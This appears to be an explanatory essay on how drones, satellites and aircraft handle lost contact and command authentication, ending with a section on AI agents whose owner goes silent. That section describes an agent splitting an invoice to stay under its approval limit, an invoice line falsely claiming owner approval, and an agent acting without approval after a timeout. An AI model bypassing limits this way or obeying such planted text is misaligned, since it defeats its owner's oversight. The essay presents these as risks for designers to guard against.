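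One emergency-landing system uses the drone's camera to look for a site. A neural network labels the image, and a second program, the monitor, checks how far to trust the labels. The monitor seemed to catch the network's errors, but these first results were only qualitative, so they don't show how often the system would mistake a road for safe ground. Earlier researchers had not agreed on what to look for, and some had treated roads as good landing sites because they are flat.

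It would also be hard to get the drone approved. Under the 2019 version of the risk assessment used in Europe, it starts in ground risk class 6 on a scale of 1 to 8, and none of the recognised safety measures lowers that. Hovering and returning don't count, because neither is meant to end in contact with the ground. Guerin and colleagues propose that a system that finds a safe landing site during the flight should count.

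### An inner and an outer fence

A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers a failsafe when a drone crosses it. The simplest one in PX4 is a cylinder around the home position, with a maximum radius and height. The drone reacts only after crossing the boundary, so it always overshoots. A multicopter flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop.

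The development version of PX4 adds a second boundary, called the contingency geofence, inside the first, which is called the emergency geofence. At the inner fence, the drone holds by default, but the operator can choose a warning, a return or a landing instead. Of the two, only crossing the outer fence can trigger flight termination. The gap between them has to give the drone room to stop, so the multicopter above needs more than 24 metres, with an allowance for wind and position errors. A fixed-wing drone needs a gap at least as wide as the radius of its holding circle.

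The inner fence has no upper limit of its own, so a drone that climbs out of control reaches the maximum height without triggering a milder response first. PX4 also doesn't check that the gap is reasonable. If an operator sets a 60-metre gap inside a fence with a 50-metre radius, the drone is in breach everywhere, and in most configurations it won't start its motors.

To enable termination at the outer fence in PX4, the operator must choose it and also change a separate setting called a circuit breaker. The developers turn termination off by default because of its "inherent danger". A multicopter without a parachute would fall, and a large enough error in its position estimate could trigger the fence while the craft was still inside. The same setting blocks automatic termination when a drone detects in flight that it has flipped over. Requiring a second setting prevents some accidental terminations,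 but if the operator forgets to change it, the outer fence can't end the flight.

Pilots can also set up a kill switch that stops all the motors. The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. That is little help at low altitude, since a drone falling freely from 120 metres hits the ground in just under five seconds.

### ArduPilot's deliberate crash

ArduPilot's ordinary failsafe for fixed-wing aircraft is meant to save the aircraft by returning it to its launch point. Its advanced failsafe prioritises protecting the surrounding airspace. According to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, the developers added it for the UAV Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules emphasised staying within a defined block of airspace. The software deliberately crashes the aircraft if it might leave that block.

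The software terminates a flight by cutting the throttle and moving the control surfaces to their limits, which puts the aircraft into a spin. Cutting the throttle alone might not contain the aircraft, because one that glides ten metres forward for every metre of descent would travel about 9 km if it started at the competition's height limit of 914 metres. PX4's termination function can instead set a fixed-wing drone's controls for a glide, which may save the drone but lets it travel further.

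The table shows how the aircraft responds with the settings for the 2014 competition, or the defaults where those settings give no figure.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| No heartbeat from the ground station for 10 seconds | Flies to a holding point, circles for two minutes, then returns to the airfield |
| No satellite navigation for 3 seconds | Circles for 30 seconds, then returns to the airfield |
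| Ground link and satellite navigation both lost | Crashes at once, if the operator has enabled this option |
| No signal from the hand controller for 1.5 seconds | Crashes |
| Aircraft crosses the geofence or the height limit | Crashes at once |
| Barometer unhealthy for 5 seconds | Crashes, unless the operator allows it to use satellite height with a safety margin |

Losing the ground link alone does not end the flight, because the aircraft can still determine its position and stay inside the boundary. If it loses only satellite navigation, its position estimate gets worse, but people on the ground can still send commands, including one to terminate the flight. If it loses both, it may cross the boundary without detecting it, and nobody can stop it.

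If the aircraft loses only its ground link or only its satellite signal, it jumps to a section of the planned mission that the operator stored for that failure. If the link or signal returns, the aircraft normally resumes its original mission, though the operator can limit how many times this happens. The operator can also set the aircraft to ignore a lost ground link if it is already on its way home, so that it doesn't abandon a landing to start the procedure again.

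A software crash can also trigger flight termination. ArduPilot runs on a main processor, and a second processor ends the flight if the two stop communicating. Without this backup, a failure of the main software would disable the protection against leaving the airspace.

### Satellites that must be able to stop transmitting

US rules have long required satellites to be able to stop their radio transmissions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* (2014), section 25.207 of the satellite rules, requires "appropriate devices" for this. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, adopted new rules to replace the old ones. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) keeps the requirement, extends it to ground stations, and lists battery life, timers and ground commands as examples of suitable devices.

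Article 22 of the Radio Regulations, an international treaty administered by the ITU, likewise requires satellites to carry devices that stop their transmissions immediately on command from the ground. The US rule for amateur satellites, in eCFR's *Space station*, also requires that operators on the ground be able to turn off the transmitter by command. But a satellite must be able to receive and carry out such a command, while a timer or a battery that runs down can still stop transmissions after the command link has failed.

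US rules require some small communications satellites that share frequencies with government weather satellites to stop transmitting automatically if they go 72 hours without receiving and verifying a reset signal from their operator's ground station. The older version of one of these rules, *47 C.F.R. § 25.259*, dates from 1997.

Cassini's command-loss timer started a search for a working radio so that the mission could continue. The 72-hour timer turns off the transmitter to protect other users, even if that disrupts the satellite's own service. If the ground station that sends the reset signals is out of action for three days, every satellite that depends on it could stop transmitting. That would be a serious false alarm, but a satellite whose receiver still works should be able to accept a command to resume transmitting.

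### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010, the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat. It relayed television and other media to North America and carried equipment that the FAA used. The Space Review reports that Intelsat did not consider the failure very serious at first, because Galaxy 15 was still serving its customers. The company sent a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, to take over.

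Galaxy 15 was in geostationary orbit, where satellites circle above the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stay over one spot. They need regular small manoeuvres to hold their positions. Without these, Galaxy 15 began to drift east from 133° west, towards other working satellites. *Space Security 2011* (2011) reports that Intelsat sent over 200,000 commands that April, trying to turn off the communications equipment or stop the drift.

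Galaxy 15's equipment stayed on and could rebroadcast any signal it received in its frequency band. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, compares it to an "open microphone". When Galaxy 15 passed a satellite using the same frequencies, it could pick up signals meant for that satellite and send a second copy back to Earth, which could interfere with that satellite's own transmission.

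Operators had to manage each pass. In July, Galaxy 15 crossed the path of another Intelsat satellite, Galaxy 13, without interrupting its service, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zombie satellite forces other spacecraft to get out of its way*. Industry officials told the newspaper that no uncontrolled satellite had ever stayed electronically active. Intelsat expected Galaxy 15 to shut down by itself in August.

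Intelsat did not regain control of Galaxy 15 until 23 December. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* explains that the solar panels had stopped facing the Sun, so the battery ran down. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* reports that the loss of power reset the command unit, as its designers had intended, and the satellite soon began accepting commands again. Engineers put it in safe mode, which ended the interference. Intelsat later blamed the failure on an apparent firmware fault and reported that the satellite had recovered all its functions.

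Galaxy 15's automatic reset worked, but only after 262 days, because the satellite first had to lose its orientation and its power. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) describes the satellite's journey of nearly nine months through the part of the orbit that serves television viewers across the Americas.

A 72-hour timer could have stopped Galaxy 15 from transmitting by about 8 April, if the timer did not depend on the faulty firmware. But it would also have cut off customers before Galaxy 12 was in place. A timer of a few weeks might have suited Galaxy 15 better, since it took time to drift close enough to other satellites to interfere with them.

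A timer that cut power to the command unit might have done more, because a power loss eventually cleared the fault. But a reset can also cause trouble, as it did on STEREO-B. Turning off a transmitter doesn't reduce the risk of a collision, because a silent satellite keeps drifting and other operators may have to move their own satellites to avoid it.

### Removing a silent satellite from its orbit

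At the end of its life, a geostationary satellite is supposed to climb out of the way. The FCC requires its lowest altitude afterwards to be at least

$$36{,}021\ \text{km} + \left(1000 \times C_R \times \frac{A}{m}\right)\ \text{km},$$

where $C_R$ describes how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, $A$ is its area in square metres and $m$ is its mass in kilograms. A satellite with a $C_R$ of 1.5 and 0.02 square metres of area per kilogram must stay above 36,051 km, about 265 km higher than the geostationary orbit. The extra height allows for sunlight gradually changing the shape of the orbit.

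The FCC requires satellites in low orbits (up to 2,000 km) that will burn up in the atmosphere to do so as soon as practicable and within five years of the end of their mission. If a satellite can manoeuvre to avoid collisions, the FCC counts its mission as over when it loses that ability.

Both rules exempt catastrophic failures, so they don't cover some of the satellites most likely to become hazards. Controllers can lower a satellite's orbit while it still responds to commands, as ESA did with Sentinel-1B, but not after the command link or the engine has failed.

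A separate device could in principle start the descent after a long period without contact. It would need its own clock and power supply, because the satellite's main computer might have failed. It would also need a way to lower the orbit of a satellite that can't point itself, such as a sail that increases air resistance. In geostationary orbit there is too little air for a sail to work, so the satellite would need a working engine it could aim. It is unclear whether any satellite has flown with a device that automatically lowers its orbit after contact is lost.

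The timeout would have to be long, because operators sometimes regain contact with a spacecraft after many months. Galaxy 15 recovered after almost nine months, and NASA regained contact with STEREO-B after 22 months, although only briefly. A six-month disposal timer would have expired before either event. With a one-year timer, a satellite in low orbit that lost contact and the ability to avoid collisions on the same day would still have four years to come down within the FCC's limit. It would be a collision hazard throughout that first year, which is a reason to choose a shorter timeout in crowded orbits.

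### False triggers and runaway craft

An automatic termination system can destroy far more healthy craft than runaways, because nearly all flights are healthy. Suppose it triggers by mistake on one flight in 1,000, while one flight in 10,000 escapes control. Over 10,000 flights, it would end about ten healthy flights and stop one runaway.

If each termination does harm $L$ and an unstopped runaway does harm $H$, the system prevents more harm than it causes only if

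$$H > 11L.$$

The value of $L$ depends on what the aircraft is flying over. Over empty land, $L$ may be little more than the price of the aircraft, while a runaway that reaches busy airspace could do thousands of times more damage, so ArduPilot's deliberate crash makes sense there. Over a city, terminating the flight can kill people on a road. With the same rate of false triggers, the system could then do more harm than it prevents, which is a strong reason to try an emergency landing first.

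Requiring two failures before termination can reduce false triggers. Suppose a healthy aircraft has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly detecting a lost link at a critical moment, and the same chance of wrongly detecting lost satellite navigation. If the errors are independent, both occur in only 1 in 10,000 such moments. But a jammer can block both signals at once, so an attacker could use ArduPilot's rule for a double loss to bring down a healthy aircraft. The rule is still reasonable in a competition over open country, where jamming is unlikely and few people are beneath the aircraft.

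Designers can also make the earliest steps reversible. A drone that holds at an inner fence can resume its flight if the pilot takes over, and a satellite that has turned off its transmitter can turn it on again. These steps stop some runaways with little disruption, but they don't help when the part that should carry them out has failed. A drone with a jammed motor controller may fly straight through the inner fence, and Galaxy 15's transmitter stayed on despite thousands of commands to turn it off. The final step therefore needs equipment that doesn't share that fault, such as ArduPilot's second processor.

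Operators can check for false triggers before they let a failsafe end a flight. Unless they enter a specific code, ArduPilot's advanced failsafe only reports when it would terminate the flight and leaves the control surfaces alone. This lets a team fly normally and count how often the failsafe would have crashed the aircraft. However, it takes about 3,000 flights without a false trigger to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 flights. ArduPilot's developers also recommend extensive testing in a simulator, where a team can cut the link or the satellite signal repeatedly without losing an aircraft.

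## How does control return, and who may take it?

When a lost signal comes back, the operator can send commands again, but the craft may be on a different route, in a different flight mode or using different equipment. Someone has to find out what state it is in before deciding what it should do next, because a hasty command can do more harm than waiting a few more minutes.

### Three ways to hand back control

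Suppose an uncrewed freighter has already turned onto its lost-link route when its link returns. Controllers have moved other traffic off that route and may have let other aircraft into the airspace the freighter left. If the remote pilot steered straight back to the original route, the freighter could hit one of those aircraft. In the sequence that Sakakeeny and colleagues use, the remote pilot and the controllers therefore agree on a route before the lost-link event can end.

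They should also decide what the aircraft will do if the link fails again. The lost-link route stored on board may start from a place the aircraft has already passed, so the pilot may need to load a new route before leaving the old one.

The pilot of a small drone usually has no air traffic controller to consult. PX4 requires the pilot to switch flight mode to take over, which prevents doing so by accident. A drone that followed the sticks as soon as the signal returned could descend onto whatever was below it if the pilot had put the hand controller down with the throttle stick at the bottom. The DesCert drone and ArduPilot's fixed-wing aircraft normally resume their missions without waiting for the pilot. That saves time after a harmless interruption, but the pilot may no longer want the mission to continue, for example because a rescue helicopter has arrived.

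On a spacecraft, the handover can take days because the ground team has to diagnose the fault first. One clue is which equipment was in use when the command-loss response stopped. If a command got through only after a switch to the spare receiver, the main one may have failed. But a ground antenna may have come back into service at about the same time, so the team needs more evidence before concluding that the main receiver has failed.

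| | When the signal returns, the craft | Normal operation resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Large uncrewed aircraft | Stays on its lost-link route | The remote pilot and controllers have agreed a new plan and the aircraft is following it |
| Small drone running PX4 | Continues its failsafe | The pilot switches flight mode |
| Spacecraft such as Cassini | Stops its response and keeps its current configuration | The ground team has diagnosed the fault and sent new commands |

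### How a craft checks who is calling

A single command was enough to stop Cassini's search for a working radio. A stranger who could send an acceptable command could also stop the search, and perhaps then steer the spacecraft. Morgan writes that fault protection on JPL spacecraft usually doesn't have to guard against sabotage, so some other part of the design has to keep strangers out.

Command authentication is a check that a command came from someone who holds a secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. A typical scheme works like this:

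1. Before launch, the operator stores the same secret key on the ground and on the craft.
2. For each command, the operator's computer combines the command, a running number and the key in a fixed calculation. The result is a short code, which the operator sends with the command and the number. The key itself never travels over the link.
3. The craft repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It carries out the command only if the two codes match and the number is higher than the last one it accepted.

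The running number prevents a stranger from reusing a recording of a genuine command. Guessing the code is rarely practical. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so one guess a second for a year would have less than a 1% chance of success, and each extra digit would halve that chance.

Encryption hides what a message contains, while authentication shows where it came from. Neither shows that a command is sensible. The commands that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, and those that turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, came from the spacecraft's own control teams.

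### Keeping strangers out without locking out the owner

The same check can lock out the owner after a fault. Suppose an operator has sent 5,000 commands when a power failure wipes the craft's record of the last command number. If the craft restarts its count from zero, it will accept a recording of any of those commands. If it starts from a million to be safe, it will reject the operator's next command, number 5,001, and every one after it until the operator realises what happened and skips past a million. If the fault has corrupted the key, the craft will reject every genuine command.

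A designer can avoid the lockout by having the craft drop the check in safe mode. But then anyone who knows the command format and has a suitable transmitter can take over, and an attacker has a reason to cause a fault. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack*, a page of security guidance for spacecraft designers, lists a safe mode that bypasses encryption as one way fault management can be used against a spacecraft. It recommends a "cyber-safe mode" that keeps both authentication and encryption on. The software and settings for this mode should be in hardware-protected memory that nobody can modify.

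Storing a spare key in that protected memory could ease the conflict. The spare could survive a fault that corrupted the main key, so the owner could get back in while the check stayed on. A spare key would not help if the circuit that performs the check had failed, so the craft would also need a second circuit.

The Aerospace Corporation also wants the spacecraft to resume its mission quickly, and suggests a target of five minutes, which designers can adapt. That leaves no time for people to diagnose a fault, and a signal from Saturn could not reach Earth in that time. The target makes sense only for a spacecraft that can repair its own software or is in close contact with its operator.

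The right balance also depends on who could send signals to the craft. Few organisations have an antenna powerful enough to command a probe beyond Saturn, so a lockout may be the greater danger there. Many more people could transmit to a satellite in low orbit or a drone over a city.

### Jamming, false signals and a known default

A craft with a well-protected command link can still follow a false navigation signal. GPS has encrypted signals for the military and open ones for everyone else. In July 2012, Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the open signals were like Monopoly money, with a detailed structure but no protection against forgery. A month earlier, in a test for the Department of Homeland Security, his group had used false signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend from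 a hover until a safety pilot took over about 3 metres above the ground.

Humphreys recommended requiring non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg) to resist false signals. He also warned that even the best defences were not foolproof.

Jamming is cruder because it blocks a signal instead of imitating it. A jammer can trigger the lost-link procedure without defeating the command link's authentication. If the procedure is public, the attacker knows what the craft will do next. For example, a drone that returns home can lead an observer to its pilot.

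This risk comes with the predictability that air traffic controllers want. It seems worth accepting for a civil freighter near Dallas, because other aircraft are always nearby and attackers usually aren't. A military drone over hostile territory is more likely to meet attackers than civil traffic, so its operators have good reason to keep its default secret. In both cases, designers can reduce the risk by not letting the default depend on a single signal that anyone can forge.

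### The disputed capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, with little visible damage. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and had then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

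American officials rejected the hijacking claim, and a senior official told Fox News it was "ludicrous". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan and that officials, speaking unofficially, blamed a malfunction. But officials could not explain how Iran had obtained the drone intact.

Independent experts disagreed about how plausible the claim was. Several of them spoke to WIRED for *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which UAS Vision reprinted as *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*:

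- John Pike, a satellite expert, said the idea that Iran had broken the military encryption sounded "like a made-for-TV movie".
- Richard Langley, a GPS expert at the University of New Brunswick, thought a takeover was theoretically possible without breaking it. But the drone would have to be one that fell back on the open civilian signal when it lost the military one.
- Humphreys pointed out that such drones have defences against false signals. He called one detail "nonsense": the engineer had blamed damage to the drone's underside on a small difference in altitude between the landing site and the real base. Anyone with the precise control that the engineer described could have corrected for that.

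Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, was more open to the claim and told the Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. The following year, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" in *Drone Hack*. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, told Iran Times that it would be "almost like science fiction" for Iran even to detect the stealthy drone.

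The claim also depends on what the drone was programmed to do when it lost its link, and published accounts conflict on this. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) doubted the engineer's story because the drone's default was to circle, not to land by itself. Analysts in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* expected it to return to base automatically. If it was programmed only to circle, false GPS signals might have moved the circle but would not explain the landing.

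The public evidence does not settle whether Iran hijacked the drone. In the engineer's account, Iran found the drone, cut its link, misled its navigation and brought it down gently, but no independent evidence confirms any of these steps. A malfunction is a simpler explanation but does not account for the drone's good condition. The Aviationist (2026) still described the hijacking as an allegation in April 2026.

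### Drones that strayed into the Baltic states

In 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russia repeatedly entered the airspace of neighbouring countries. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 in Estonian airspace on 12 days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six fell in Estonia, including one that hit a power station chimney on 25 March. On 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, NATO scrambled jets, and people in all three Baltic states received brief alerts to seek shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

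Russian interference is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Herem listed it alongside human or technical errors in setting the routes. He had no confirmed explanation for one drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. *Συναγερμός στη Βαλτική* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, reports that Latvian authorities were still examining whether Russian electronic warfare had diverted a drone that NATO jets shot down over eastern Latvia in August.

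Herem accepted Ukraine's assurance that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near the border, so the 39 strays were at most about 2% of the total, and most stayed for only minutes. But even that many are a serious problem for a country that can only watch them, warn its people or shoot. Estonia's radars detect objects flying below 100 metres only intermittently, and Herem estimated that keeping its defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people.

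Estonia could not expect to take control of a stray drone and land it safely. Even if the drone still had a working command link, the checks that stopped Russian forces from taking control would stop Estonian controllers too.

### ISEE-3: a borrowed spacecraft

Some craft outlast the teams and equipment that controlled them. NASA launched the International Sun-Earth Explorer-3, or ISEE-3, in 1978 and put it into hibernation in 1997. According to eoPortal, NASA later disposed of the special hardware for communicating with it and had no money to replace it. In March 2014, a 20-metre antenna in Bochum, Germany, picked up the probe's signal as it approached Earth. Unless someone changed its course before it flew past in August, it would not return for thousands of years.

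Skycorp, a small Californian company, raised money from the public and asked to take over. On 21 May, NASA signed an agreement, its first for a spacecraft that it had stopped using and did not plan to use again. The terms in the agreement with NASA kept authority over the probe with the agency:

- Skycorp needed fresh permission at each stage, and NASA could withdraw permission at any time.
- The agreement covered only the plan to contact ISEE-3 and move it to L1, a point between Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can stay with little fuel. If that failed, Skycorp would need a new agreement for any other plan.
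- NASA would share the documents it had already found but would not look for more. It had destroyed some of them under its normal rules for keeping records.
- NASA would provide no money or facilities, and no more than 80 hours of help with factual questions.

On 29 May, the team made two-way contact through the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico and began sending commands, as NASA (2014) confirmed. The planned move failed that July because of a propulsion fault.

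ISEE-3 had no way to check any of these permissions. *Success! Private Group Makes Contact with 36-Year-Old NASA Spacecraft* reports that the probe had no onboard computer. Its circuits could respond to a correctly formed command, but could not tell whether it came from NASA, Skycorp or someone with no permission. The practical barriers were on Earth. A caller needed a very powerful transmitter and the command documents, which NASA released only under export controls and a separate confidentiality agreement. Those barriers protected the probe from strangers, but the lost documents and discarded equipment also made it harder for NASA to regain control.

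### IMAGE: a satellite that came back by itself

NASA lost contact with IMAGE, a satellite that studied Earth's magnetic surroundings, on 18 December 2005. Engineers thought its power supply had tripped and hoped that a long eclipse in 2007 would restart it by cutting off power, as a loss of power later restarted Galaxy 15. When IMAGE still sent no signal after the eclipse, NASA declared the mission over.

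On 20 January 2018, Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in British Columbia, found an unexpected signal in his nightly scan of the sky. He matched its changing frequency to the orbit of NASA's IMAGE satellite and emailed the mission's lead scientist. According to NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery*, five American antennas then found signals consistent with IMAGE, but the former mission director wanted proof. Engineers provided it on 30 January by decoding the data and finding the satellite's identification number, 166.

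Old recordings showed that IMAGE had been transmitting since at least October 2016. NASA had not noticed for some 15 months because it had stopped listening. The control room's hardware and operating systems no longer existed, and the team had to borrow a tape reader from another mission to recover its old files.

Tilley only listened, and NASA kept the authority to command the satellite. NASA could use the identification number to confirm that the satellite was IMAGE, but the satellite could not use it to identify who was sending commands. NASA's published accounts do not describe how the satellite checked its commands, so it is unclear whether it could have rejected those from an unauthorized sender.

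NASA lost the signal again on 24 February. *Latest Updates from NASA on IMAGE Recovery* (Hatfield, 2018) reports that the signal returned strongly on 9 May and that engineers then sent commands from Wallops Island in Virginia, but IMAGE acknowledged only a small fraction of them. NASA did not know why. Unless a satellite reports that it has rejected a command, engineers may be unable to tell whether it rejected the command or never received it. SpaceRef's *NASA IMAGE Status report 28 August 2018* (2018) reported that engineers could no longer lock on to the signal by late August. They were still sending commands but could not tell whether any had arrived.

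## What do these procedures suggest for AI agents that lose their principal?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through other software, such as an email account, a database or a bank's website. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. If the principal falls ill, loses a phone or stops reading messages, the agent's network connection and passwords still work, so it can usually carry on unsupervised.

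Agents can now do a lot of work before anyone has to check on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 80 hours, or ten working days, in less than six months.

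These figures come largely from software tasks, and they don't show how long an agent can safely run alone. A model fails half the tasks at the limit of its horizon, and it may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would. But an owner who can hand over several days' work has less reason to check on the agent every day, so a long silence is less likely to worry anyone.

### Comparisons that others have made

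Language models already command some drones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system in which the model starts a mission and a separate server monitors it. The server sends the drone home if the battery falls to 25% or the drone crosses its geofence, and lands it at 10%, with "no model in the loop". If the link fails, the autopilot's own failsafe takes over. The designers did this so that the model would not have to monitor the whole flight. It should also keep the model's slow responses or errors from delaying the drone's return.

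Astraqua, a technology company, argues that satellites, drones, robots and vehicles should not treat lost contact as a fault. A satellite may be in touch with the ground only briefly, and a drone may fly into a radio shadow. This reasoning holds for short gaps, but spacecraft designers usually treat silence as a fault once it has lasted several days, so the argument supports a long timeout better than no timeout.

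Neither source applies a lost-link procedure to an agent that does office work. Applying one requires inferring from aircraft and spacecraft. Below, only the claims with a named source rest on published work about agents.

### An owner who stops answering

Suppose an agent works for a small firm that sells garden tools. It pays about six invoices each working day. It can pay regular suppliers up to $2,000 by itself, but the owner has to approve any other payment. It is also halfway through moving 12,000 customer records to a new database, at the old provider's limit of 1,000 a day.

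The owner answers a question at 9:00 on a Monday and then falls silent for ten days. She usually replies within a day, and her longest unannounced silence in the past year was four days.

### A timer that only a genuine instruction resets

Cassini's command-loss timer restarted with each command from Earth, and few other signals that reached its antenna could be mistaken for one. An AI agent receives many more messages, including supplier emails, bank notices and messages from other programs. If any of these reset the agent's own command-loss timer, the timer would never expire.

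Some messages from the owner's own account shouldn't reset the timer either. Suppose she scheduled a message that tells the agent every Monday to pay the week's invoices, and it arrives on day 7. If it reset the timer, the agent would return to normal as though she were back. The message shows what she wanted when she wrote it, perhaps months ago, not whether she is there now. MAVSDK can mislead a drone in the same way by sending heartbeats after the program using it has frozen.

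The timer also needs a reliable way to identify the sender. An invoice might contain the sentence "the owner has approved all payments until Friday", and a model that reads it could wrongly treat this as an instruction. A separate program that resets the timer only when the owner logs in and sends an instruction would avoid this. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a related proposal by Saurabh Deochake to revoke the access of AI agent swarms through credentials bound to a heartbeat.

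Ordinary expiry dates are a poor substitute. Agents often get access through tokens, digital passes that stop working after a set time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through. The garden firm could have both problems. A 90-day token for the bank would last far longer than the owner's silence. A seven-day token for the new database, issued when the move began six days earlier, would expire on day 1 with 5,000 records still to move.

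Asking the owner for confirmation more often could make matters worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who receive too many requests grant broad permissions to make them stop. It seems better to let the owner's ordinary instructions reset the timer, as ordinary commands did on Cassini, and to ask for a separate confirmation only when she has had no other reason to write.

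### A default that other people know

SERA.14083(d) requires air traffic controllers to assume that a silent aircraft is following the published procedure, which lets them keep other traffic out of its way. If the garden firm's part-time bookkeeper knows that the agent stops paying most invoices after five days without contact, she can pay the urgent ones herself. Otherwise, she may assume that the agent is still paying them until a supplier cancels a delivery.

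Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* gives related advice for agents that fail completely or behave unexpectedly. It recommends that firms write and rehearse manual procedures beforehand and keep their contact details up to date. This is a vendor's guidance and offers no measurements, but the advice about contacts matters here because a default that tells the agent to alert the bookkeeper is useless if the address belongs to someone who left last year.

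A fixed default also leaves the agent less room to improvise. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it, but the scanning service is down. The agent could find another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and either way it would complete the upload that the user asked for. The same problem can arise when the agent's owner is absent. If a $3,600 invoice needs her approval, the agent could split it into two payments of $1,800, each below its limit. This would pay the supplier but bypass the protection that the limit was meant to provide. A default of leaving unapproved invoices unpaid prevents this, provided that something enforces it.

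The firm should disclose the agent's default only to the few people who would have to act on it. A fraudster who knew that the agent kept paying regular suppliers for five days could send a false invoice in a supplier's name as soon as the owner went quiet. Aircraft procedures, by contrast, have to be public because any pilot or controller might meet the aircraft.

### Graded steps

The owner could set the following steps in advance.

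| Time since her last genuine instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | Works as usual |
| 3 days | Tries her second address and accepts no new tasks |
| 5 days | Alerts the bookkeeper and pays only the bills on a short list, such as rent, electricity and wages |
| 30 days | Stops altogether |

Her longest ordinary silence was four days, so the three-day step will sometimes be a false alarm, but this only means one extra message for her and a short delay to new work. The five-day step is more disruptive, and her usual silences end before it. JPL's rule that a response should begin with its mildest action suits agents too, mainly because an agent is at least as likely as a spacecraft to misread silence.

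Each step in the table reduces what the agent may do, but a timer can also be set up to expand it. *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents*, an anonymous hypothetical case, describes a founder named Alice whose agent transfers funds, revokes access credentials and publishes encrypted data, with no further approval, if she gives no sign of life for seven days. In the story, Alice has died. If she had instead spent ten days in hospital, unable to respond, she would have returned to find her money moved and her data public. Voyager 2's false alarm in 1978 caused trouble in a similar way, because the spacecraft first responded to silence by switching its receiver.

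### Work that must finish first

The garden firm's half-moved records resemble, on a small scale, a spacecraft's critical sequence. If the agent stopped on day 5, the records of 1,000 customers would still be only in the old database. Staff would have to search two systems, and if a customer asked the firm to delete her details, they might remain in one of the systems.

An archived manual from the delivery company DroneUp covers this kind of interruption for a drone that lowers parcels on a winch. After 45 seconds without contact, the drone flies home if the winch is locked. If it isn't, the drone waits another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then tries to pull the line in and waits 30 seconds more. If the winch is still unlocked after 105 seconds, the drone lets the line out and flies home.

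The deadline in that rule is as useful as the exemption. The owner could likewise list the record move in advance as a task to finish, with a deadline of day 8. The move needs six days, so it would normally end on day 6. If the provider's system broke down on day 2 and the move could not finish by day 8, the agent would stop at a point where no record was half-copied.

She also has to define where the task ends. If the last step of the move is to delete the old database, the agent should leave that step undone, because the old copy is the only way to restore the data if the new one has errors. It should also set aside records that need a decision, such as 300 customers with two different addresses, instead of guessing.

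Only the owner should be able to add to the list of exempt tasks. If the agent could add to it while out of contact, it could justify finishing almost any task. Paying an invoice isn't normally exempt. A bank transfer already under way should be allowed to finish, but that doesn't justify starting another.

The owner would benefit from rehearsing a stop partway through the move. NEAR's team skipped that kind of rehearsal before the spacecraft's engine burn. A small firm can do one in an afternoon with a copy of 50 records.

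### Listening and leaving a log

After the firm's agent stops paying invoices, it should keep listening for the owner, as a spacecraft does in safe mode. It should listen on more than one channel, because she may have lost the phone or account she normally uses. But a stranger could write from a new address and claim to be her. To avoid being locked out of her own agent, she needs a backup way to prove who she is, such as a code on paper in the firm's safe.

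Suppose she returns at 9:00 on day 10, a Thursday, after a stay in hospital. The agent has received 48 invoices since she last wrote. In the first week, it paid 25 of the 30 that arrived and held five that needed her approval. In the second week, it paid two from the short list and held the other 16. It has also moved the remaining 6,000 records and set aside 300 of them for her. She needs to see all this, along with the time of each step and the message that the agent took as her last instruction.

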